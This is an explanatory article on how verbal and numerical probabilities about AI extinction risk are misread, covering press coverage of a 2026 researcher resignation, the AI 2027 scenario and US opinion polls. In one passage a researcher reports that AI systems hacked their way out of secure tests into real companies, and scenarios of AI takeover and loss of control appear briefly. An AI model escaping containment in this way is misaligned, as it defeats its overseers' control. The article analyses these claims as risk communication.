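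Directionality can outweigh probability when people judge a forecast afterwards. In another of Teigen's experiments, one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told a different group that the price had reached $20, two thirds said the forecaster who said "possible" was more right.

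"Unlikely" is a standard term in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but it also seems to make listeners more likely to think that a scientist disagrees with other scientists. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, a scientist on a television panel described the chance of a 3°C temperature rise. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 53% of participants thought the scientist disagreed with the rest of the panel, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it.

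| Forecast | Scientists out of 100 who would agree (average guess) | Readers who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" that it will | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" that it will not | 40 | 39% |

Readers have some reason to hear disagreement in "unlikely", because people often use it to answer an estimate that seems too high. In an earlier study, people tended to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely" if someone had just said 50%, but as "a chance" if someone had just said 10%.

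The word "unlikely" can also make an outcome seem to lack evidence. When participants saw a graph of sea-level projections and had to say which rise was "unlikely", about 60% chose a value outside the range shown. When the phrase was "a small possibility" instead, 23% did so in one experiment and 11% in another. Someone told that AI is "unlikely" to automate half of all jobs might therefore assume that none of the projections showed it, even though ten did.

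The effect on perceived agreement shrank or vanished when the forecast went beyond what participants themselves expected. Many people presumably find extinction from AI far-fetched, so changing "unlikely" to "a small chance" might do little to convince them that experts agree about it. The wording made little difference to how concerned people were about the four IPCC forecasts, but in the next experiment "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

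### What a number suggests about the speaker

As the third row of the table shows, a numerical range worked much like "a small probability". A 10% chance of something happening is also a 90% chance of it not happening, but the sentence mentions only the first. Teigen's review reports that people explaining a 30% chance of success gave reasons for success about as often as reasons for failure. For bad outcomes, most gave reasons why the outcome would happen even when its probability was below 30%. Someone who hears "there is a 10% chance that AI will automate half of all jobs" may therefore start thinking about how it would happen.

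Numbers convey less clearly than words what the speaker wants people to do. Among participants who got only a number for the migraine treatment, 58% recommended it and 42% advised against it. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found a similar trade-off: words conveyed recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and numbers did the opposite. If the economist says "10%", one reader might decide to retrain and another might decide against it, and both could think they were following expert advice.

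Numbers also make a speaker seem more expert, because people assume they come from measurements or calculations. The economist's numbers do, although the projections might be poor. An AI researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction may be reporting a personal judgement, and a listener who imagines a calculation will have too much confidence in the estimate. However, according to a principle that Teigen reviews, an estimate should be only as precise as the subject allows, and a speaker who gives an exact figure for something nobody can calculate may lose credibility.

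How a number affects a forecaster's reputation also depends on the outcome. Earlier research had suggested that forecasters keep more credibility if they use numbers. Collins and Mandel found this only when a forecaster had given an event a low probability and it happened. When the event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words came off better, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. Nobody would be left to judge a forecaster after human extinction, so only the finding about events that didn't happen could matter for low-probability forecasts of extinction. If this finding carries over to AI and humanity survives, researchers who said "10%" will look worse than those who said "unlikely", even if 10% was a good estimate.

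### "There is a 60% probability" and "I am 60% certain"

"There is a 60% probability" sounds like a description of the world, whereas "I am 60% certain" describes the speaker's state of mind. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) found a similar division in the *New York Times*. Writers who used words such as "chance" and "likely" gave numbers and cited external evidence more often than writers who used words such as "sure" and "certain". The second group more often expressed a personal judgement.

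People also choose different numbers for the two kinds of statement. Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, found that people consistently gave a higher figure for their own certainty than for the certainty of the event. For example, someone might say both "I am 70% certain that this runner will win" and "it is 60% certain that this runner will win". So if one AI researcher says there is a 60% probability that AI will automate half of all jobs by 2050, and another is 70% certain of it, they may not disagree.

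A listener who hears "I am 60% certain" learns the likelihood but not whether the speaker has studied the question for years or guessed. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" is the natural way to state a p(doom), but it sounds like a claim about objective odds, like those of a ten-sided die, even when the speaker is only reporting a belief.

Personal wording can also affect how people see the speaker. Teigen's review describes a study in which people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". Løhre (2020) found that decision-makers can seem less competent when they admit personal uncertainty than when they call the situation uncertain, although people say they prefer leaders who are honest about both. An AI researcher who wants to seem competent therefore has a reason to say "the odds are unclear" instead of "I don't know",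 even if they are uncertain mainly because of their own lack of knowledge.

Claiming to be certain doesn't necessarily help either. Teigen's lecture reports that people found a plain statement, such as "Jack has two cars", more believable than "It is certain that Jack has two cars". Teigen suggests that mentioning certainty hints that somebody has doubted the claim, and makes a fact sound like a judgement. "Certain" can also suggest a minimum, since someone who is certain that Jack has two cars may think he has three. Adding "it is certain that" to "AI will automate half of all jobs" might therefore persuade fewer people, and lead some to expect that AI will automate more than half.

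## How have large claims about AI been misread in public?

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

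Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher, Marks, posted in a personal capacity that developers believe AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years.

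Coxon's post drew over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in the *Fortune* commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. A very similar 2024 resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed the difference mostly to timing, since data centres had become unpopular over the preceding months. He also pointed out that a claim can spread through repetition whether or not it is true, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Leike's.

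### A firm belief in a possibility

"Earnestly believe" is a strong phrase, but the belief Coxon and Hubinger describe is that AI *could* kill everyone. A homeowner can earnestly believe that their house could burn down and still expect to find it standing tomorrow. Similarly, Hubinger could be almost certain that AI could kill everyone and give it a 15% chance of doing so. His sentence does suggest more than a bare possibility, because few people would write it about a one-in-a-billion danger. But it doesn't specify how likely the outcome is, and the experiments on "possible" and "can" give some reason to think that listeners will assume too high a probability.

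Hubinger attributed the belief to his colleagues as well as himself, but he gave the percentage in a separate sentence as his own, switching from "we" to "I". His "within the next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "by the end of the decade" runs only to about 2030. If the chance were exactly 10% and the danger were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. The danger probably isn't the same every year, because Hubinger's worry is about systems that don't exist yet, and his post doesn't give enough information to work out a figure for 2030.

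"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit. Most readers will take it to mean a little over 10%, though someone who thought the chance was 60% could truthfully write the same thing.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that he thinks most people could then die.

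| Speaker | Outcome | Period or condition | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Everyone dies | By the end of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | In the next few years | "Could" |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control | If superintelligence comes before more robust alignment | "I expect" |

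Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment first could agree with Christiano and still think the overall danger is small. Coxon's sentence is unusual because it is about what AI developers believe, so it could be true even if AI turned out to be harmless.

These statements include little about the strength of their grounds. Marks came closest to addressing this when he wrote that AI systems from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies, and that current methods can only "nudge" AI towards better behaviour. Those are reasons to take the danger seriously, but a reader can't determine from them whether the right number is 2% or 40%.

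### Coxon's date and Hubinger's number

The clearest mistake in the coverage was a headline on a small AI news site, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). It combined Hubinger's 10% figure with Coxon's date of 2030 and attributed both to Coxon. The article itself correctly attributed the figure and its ten-year period to Hubinger.

Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite swap and attributed Hubinger's time frame to Coxon. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* put quotation marks around what looks like a blend of the two posts, combining Coxon's "kill us all" with Hubinger's decade. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* went further and conflated the two men, describing Hubinger as a former employee.

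Larger outlets made subtler errors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by reporting that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had given that timeframe, but Hubinger had not, as the article's own quotation from his post showed. Here too, readers had to continue past the opening to correct the error.

*Fox Business* gave *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) a second title for browser tabs and search results, which says a senior Anthropic official "admits" that the extinction risk is greater than 10%. People admit facts, so "admits" makes the estimate by the researcher, Hubinger, sound like something he and Anthropic already knew and had been hiding. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "more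 than 10%" to "10%", and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards". A reader who thinks proper safeguards are likely would infer a much lower overall chance than Hubinger gave.

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* applies Hubinger's number to whether AI could kill everyone. His number was for extinction itself, and he had kept the two separate in his post. The BBC used almost the same wording as CBS, as quoted by the technology site Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone means a 90% chance that it couldn't. If AI had a 10% chance of becoming able to kill everyone, and would then do so half the time, the chance of extinction would be 5%. Few readers will parse the headline that carefully, and most probably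 took from it roughly what he meant.

Coverage could also understate the claim. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) began with researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would cover even a one-in-a-million chance.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger and Marks accurately but then overstated what they had written. He described them as building a weapon of mass destruction that "they likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". Hubinger had put the chance of extinction above 10%, which is far from "likely", although his remark about having no plan could support the conditional claim that Anthropic probably couldn't control superintelligence if it built it today. Newport also wrote that the researchers had declared no interest in stopping,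 but Marks's post says that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

Two articles reported Hubinger's probability estimate accurately, and needed only a sentence or two to do so. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that such probabilities are not measurements. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* made the same distinction and added that he considers the risk from current models low.

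### One in ten, inside the labs and outside

Many people who understood the number were still alarmed by it. Axios suggested that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" in which a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the labs hear a safety warning. Almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, and Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

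People who are as alarmed by 10% as they would be by a dangerous plane aren't misreading it. If Hubinger means that his best estimate is above 10%, their alarm is reasonable even if his grounds are weak. Being uncertain doesn't make the estimate any lower, just as it didn't lower the engineer's 10% for the new machine.

The comparison with Boeing misleads mainly about the grounds for the figure. An aircraft maker's figure would come from test flights and records of failed parts, but Geoffrey Hinton, who puts his own p(doom) at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Nobody should assume that a p(doom) will hold up next week, as they should with a figure from Boeing. The passenger in the comparison is sitting on a current aircraft, while the warning concerns the next generation. That matches Hubinger's worry, but a listener can easily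 miss this detail and may then decide that today's chatbots have a one-in-ten chance of killing them.

Some researchers may use "10%" to mean only that nobody knows and that the danger deserves attention. Then the number describes their confidence and the public has mistaken it for a likelihood, though the speaker is more to blame for that than the audience. (Some people think that such numbers should not appear in public at all.)

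### A story set in 2027

Many people have read "AI 2027" as a firm prediction, but Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* called it speculative fiction. The article reported that Coxon had praised "AI 2027" to *Wired* and said he might write something similar next.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a slowdown lets people keep control. A story like this needs dates, and the year in the title looks like a forecast of when these events will happen.

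The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. (A median is the date by which someone thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening.) The most likely year and the median can be far apart, as these invented figures show.

| Year of arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
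|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 43% |

A forecaster might consider 2027 the most likely year for transformative AI to arrive, yet give that year only a 20% chance and have a median estimate of 2030. The forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027, but a reader who took it to mean "AI will arrive in 2027" would be attributing to the forecaster a claim they thought improbable.

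The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved the project's forecasts much earlier. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that a system able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the update's authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

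The authors weren't making a firm prediction with the scenario in 2025, and their new forecast isn't firm either, although people who misread the scenario that way may feel that they were right all along. The new forecast is conditional, and for the larger milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, the authors' estimates range from 35% to 65%, so they disagree about whether it is more likely than not. None of these figures is a probability of extinction, which is only one of the scenario's two endings. The size of the revision also suggests that little evidence was needed to move the earlier estimates, which is a reason not to treat the new ones as settled.

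### Overconfidence

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a large claim for a fault it doesn't have. For example, a critic might call Hubinger overconfident because nobody can know that AI will kill everyone, but Hubinger didn't claim to know that.

The charge is fair against Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate Axios gave as 99.99%. To justify that, he would need to rule out nearly every way people might succeed in controlling AI or decide not to build it. The charge can also be fair against a 10% estimate. Newport, for instance, argued that today's language models are too uneven in their abilities to become superintelligent on their own. If he is right, much of the case for "more than 10% within the next decade" fails.

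Forlini mixed up two kinds of confidence in her commentary. She credited the post's reach partly to Coxon's "authoritative confidence" in the threat, then complained, with reason, that he had offered no proof or specific examples. Readers can tell from a post on X that the writer sounds confident, but it is harder for them to tell whether he has good evidence, and Coxon gave them little to judge by. The tech journalist Taylor Lorenz made the same complaint more sharply when she accused him of "vagueposting". The objection works well against a warning that asks the public to trust insiders, but Coxon was mainly appealing to other researchers, who can see the evidence for themselves.

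### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward, however unlikely, outweighs any finite loss. Critics of AI warnings sometimes see the same trick in the claim that even a tiny probability of a terrible enough outcome justifies anything.

Some arguments about AI do rely on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of lives. A one-in-a-billion chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive gives an expected loss of 8 lives, which wouldn't justify much. If the speaker also counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future, the expected loss rises to about 10 million lives. The argument then depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can check, so the critic is right to be suspicious of it.

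A 10% chance that AI kills everyone alive today amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, so the argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes or future generations. People insure their homes against fires that are far less likely. Critics who compare Hubinger's argument to Pascal's wager therefore misread it, because he didn't claim that the probability was minute.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the speaker would give the same advice if the probability were a thousand times smaller. If so, the advice doesn't depend on the probability, and the comparison with Pascal is fair.

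The critic may really mean that the 10% has no basis, which is a different objection. A reader raised a similar one in an online discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*. *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, since we can't be confident that it is more than a decade away. The reader replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so each one should start with a chance well below 1%, and only evidence could raise it. The reader saw little such evidence, because current models lacked abilities that superintelligence would need. Recent progress makes that last point much harder to defend than it was a few years ago, but the reader was right to ask for evidence, because a 1% floor that comes only from not knowing is weaker than a 1% estimate based on evidence.

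### Marketing

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported a possible valuation of nearly $2 trillion and a listing as early as mid-October. Warnings that AI might end the world also make it sound powerful, and critics told Axios that the big AI companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would keep out smaller rivals.

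The linguist Emily Bender had made a similar criticism in May. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported that she saw such warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Critics quoted with her argued that the warnings distract from the harm AI companies are already doing. In remarks carried by GDN Online, the computer scientist Wendy Hall also told the BBC that some of the September posts could be "PR and marketing". She also pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values, a reaction that marketing would normally try to avoid.

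Coxon's finances don't fit the theory well. He told Axios that he had left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he wouldn't profit from a higher valuation. Hubinger still works there, so this defense doesn't cover him. A better reply to the charge, made in Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, is that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers about the danger by 2008, long before there was anything to sell. Goedecke is inclined to doubt the danger himself, but he thinks that people who have spelled out their views for two decades deserve to be treated as sincere.

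The marketing charge matters more for some claims than for others. Coxon's sentence was about what AI developers believe, so evidence that they were pretending would refute it. The charge is also fair when a company asks people to believe in the power of a product they can't examine. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make extinction less likely. At most, it removes one reason to believe Hubinger's estimate, which leaves readers with the view they held before he posted it.

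Sincerity doesn't support the number either, because people can be sincerely afraid and badly wrong about the odds. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "completely genuine", and he may well be right. The researchers do have one advantage, since they see new models before the public does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the gap at weeks for finished models and months for early training data. That early access is a reason to give their judgement some weight and to ask them for the evidence.

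### Crying wolf

Lichtenberg counted at least five notable resignations or group statements about safety from AI companies since 2023, and humanity has survived. But most warnings about AI have been about a future danger, unlike the cries of wolf in the fable, which the villagers could check right away. If several people repeat the same warning before the predicted date has passed, their warnings don't count as several false alarms.

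The accusation is fair when someone confidently predicts something by a certain date and it doesn't happen. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, and that error is relevant when judging their later claims.

An estimate of 10% is much harder to disprove. Someone might think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and one who gives it 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, their confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both forecasters thought survival was likely. Had the first forecaster said 95%, it would fall to about 5%. Survival would therefore be strong evidence against Yampolskiy's estimate but very weak evidence against Hubinger's. Because waiting can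 barely test Hubinger's estimate, people who want to know whether it is any good will have to look at the reasons for it.

In January 2031, people who remember the merged headlines' "10% chance AI kills us by 2030" could think that the deadline has passed, when Hubinger's period still has more than five years to run. Some may wrongly attribute the 2030 forecast to Coxon and decide that he raised a false alarm.

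In the fable, people also stop coming when the boy calls. So far, warnings about AI haven't followed that pattern. Coxon's came after years of similar warnings and reached far more people than Leike's had. Lichtenberg attributes this to the public having already turned against data centres, which suggests that the response to a warning depends a good deal on things other than the speaker's record.

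### What lawmakers did with the warning

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Gaydio reported that the former British minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on AI and cited Hubinger.

The politicians might have said the same things even if they had read the posts closely, because a chance of more than 10% that everyone dies within ten years is alarming enough without the mistaken date of 2030. The date would matter more for the details of a law, such as how many years a regulator has to set up before the danger peaks.

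Nobody has compared people who read an accurate headline with people who read a merged one, so it is a plausible guess that merged headlines harmed the public's understanding. The headlines here stand out because they went wrong, so they don't indicate what share of the coverage did. The harm to the debate is easier to see. Much of the debate was about whether Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, and comparatively little was about why Hubinger's number was above 10% and not above 1%.

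## What do surveys about AI risk measure?

American polls in 2025 and 2026 put the share of people who see AI as a threat to humanity's survival at 27%, 53%, 63% and 73%. In the poll that found 27%, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Opinion may have shifted between polls, but the pollsters also asked different questions. Some asked how likely the outcome was, some how concerned people were about it, and some how much it mattered compared with other problems.

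### Likelihood, concern and priority

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future", as part of a long questionnaire that also covered unrelated topics such as grocery prices. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% said very likely and 34% said somewhat likely. The combined share was 53%, which differs from the sum of the two figures because of rounding.

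In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI will end the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. People can be very concerned about something they think is very unlikely, as a parent might be about an accident when a child crosses a busy road. Some respondents probably answer based on how bad the outcome would be, while others also consider how likely it is, and the pollster can't tell which they did.

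Later that month YouGov asked 1,000 people about both likelihood and concern for nine possible causes of extinction. These are six of them.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Worldwide inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

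The two columns mostly agree, but an act of God ranks well above AI on likelihood and slightly below it on concern. Perhaps people who expect God to end the world don't dread it, or see no point in worrying about it. A pollster who asked only about concern would have wrongly inferred that respondents considered AI the more likely cause.

Questions about priority produce the widest range of answers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. This means roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else, so expecting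 extinction made very little difference to how people ranked the issue.

"Don't care" goes too far, though, because a voter can care about AI and still put healthcare and the cost of living first. Far more voters call AI a priority when they don't have to choose. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. That statement puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so voters could agree without ranking AI above any other problem. A voter who lists AI as one of two top issues can name only one other. The polls were three years apart, but AI was much more prominent by 2026, so the dates are unlikely to explain a fall from 70% to 6%.

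Timing could explain why people who think extinction is likely don't treat it as urgent. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51% thought so about the next thousand years. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity centuries from now can reasonably vote on more immediate concerns, such as grocery prices. Jain also suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects of AI in their own lives.

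SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that a majority who really thought AI would probably destroy humanity should have produced boycotts and a voting bloc, yet what organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety drew around 300 people in London. It also treats the absence of AI from Gallup's March 2026 list of national worries as a sign that Americans weren't worried about it. But Gallup asked only about sixteen categories of its own choosing, so the list can't show how people would have rated AI. The argument about protests is better, but it assumes that the 53% hold the belief that headlines attribute to them.

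### What the 53% agreed to

Yahoo/YouGov asked about five predictions in the same grid, and a majority called every one of them likely.

| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 60% |
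| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Because 61% and 63% add up to more than 100%, at least 23% of respondents must have said both that AI will likely never surpass human intelligence and that it will likely become too intellectually advanced to control. The two predictions could both come true, but few people would expect both. Many respondents seem to have used "somewhat likely" for anything they couldn't rule out.

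Earlier in the same survey, Yahoo/YouGov asked what effect AI would have on humanity, and 47% said mostly negative. So at least one respondent in twenty said AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't say its effect would be mostly negative. The earlier question had a "not sure" option, which 13% chose. The grid of predictions didn't have one, so people with no opinion still had to give one.

The 53% is therefore closer to the share of Americans who wouldn't dismiss the idea than to the share who expect it to happen. The order of the predictions may be more informative than the percentages, and destruction came last. Android Central (2025) nevertheless reported in its headline that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day", turning "somewhat likely" into a firm forecast.

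The 63% figure comes from a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15, 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It combines three answers about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles, 17% of respondents called that risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. One reader might take "moderate risk" to mean a 1% chance and another a 40% chance, and combining it with "almost certain" hides most of the disagreement.

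The coverage also introduced mistakes. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has an accurate headline, but its summary says that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", when more of them chose a higher level than chose moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a judgement about risk as an emotion, but people can judge a risk to be moderate without being afraid of it.

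The difference between the 53% of October 2025 and the 63% of September 2026 doesn't show that Coxon's warning changed people's minds, because one poll asked how likely a prediction was and the other asked how large a risk was. SmarterArticles writes that the September week "did move the numbers", which may be true, but measuring a change requires asking the same question twice. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares levels of concern in 2023 and 2026. The share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

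Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reported the highest figure, with 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each weaken the claim, so a person who thinks extinction has a 1% chance can honestly say they are concerned. When the poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

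Polls also ask about different sizes of harm under different conditions, often with similar headlines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which covers everything from one injury to extinction. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. That survey asked about harm from AI developed without proper safeguards, while Yahoo/YouGov's question had no such condition. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious". "Serious" could refer to how bad the harm would be or how likely it is, so the poll doesn't show what the parties disagree about.

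Changing the wording or order of questions doesn't always change the results much. Between its two polls in April 2023, YouGov reordered its questions and removed a mention of "profound risks" that had come before the question about extinction, but 46% of respondents were concerned in both polls. YouGov also tested three descriptions of a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the description gave no arguments, 61% when it gave only the supporters' case and 60% when it gave both sides.

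Naming a particular danger seems to matter more. Early in the second poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons causing the end of the human race, 66% were. The general question should have drawn at least as much concern, because it covers nuclear weapons along with every other cause. In a separate survey, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, although AI is a technology too. Respondents may not think of a danger until somebody mentions it.

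### An evening at Harvard

The much smaller survey at Harvard is the best evidence that people can answer these questions separately. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

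About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them filled in the survey both before and after it. Kestin and Soares asked the same three questions each time, about the probability of catastrophe if AI development went largely unimpeded, confidence in that estimate, and priority.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
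| Agreed it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Respondents chose from seven bands, so a few people crossing the 60% line could move the median by a whole band. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose by only about six points.

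People who raised their probability also tended to become more confident in it, with a correlation of 0.29 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and gaining clarity. It could also mean that some of the audience confused the two questions. Someone who leaves a talk more convinced that AI is dangerous might give a higher answer to both, without considering whether their estimate is now better supported. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, but it is low enough to show that respondents weren't just giving the same answer twice.

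Confidence rose most among the people who knew least. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic before, nine raised their probability and none lowered it, and the group's average confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their probability and two lowered it. An hour with one speaker gives newcomers some new reasons but few ways to check them. Self-reported confidence measures how sure people feel, not how strong their evidence is.

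The audience was self-selected, and only about half of those who attended are in the matched sample. The speaker whose arguments the study tested was also one of its authors, and the other author was the interviewer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk, though the survey was anonymous. The study also had no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from thinking about the question a second time.

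The bands could also inflate very low estimates. The lowest was "Under 5%", described as "very unlikely or impossible", and Kestin and Soares counted everyone in it as 2.5%. If a respondent thought the chance was one in a million, this would have multiplied their estimate by 25,000. Few people at this event may have held that view, but the error could matter a lot in a survey of the general public.

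### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments). The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with the experts' 6%. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

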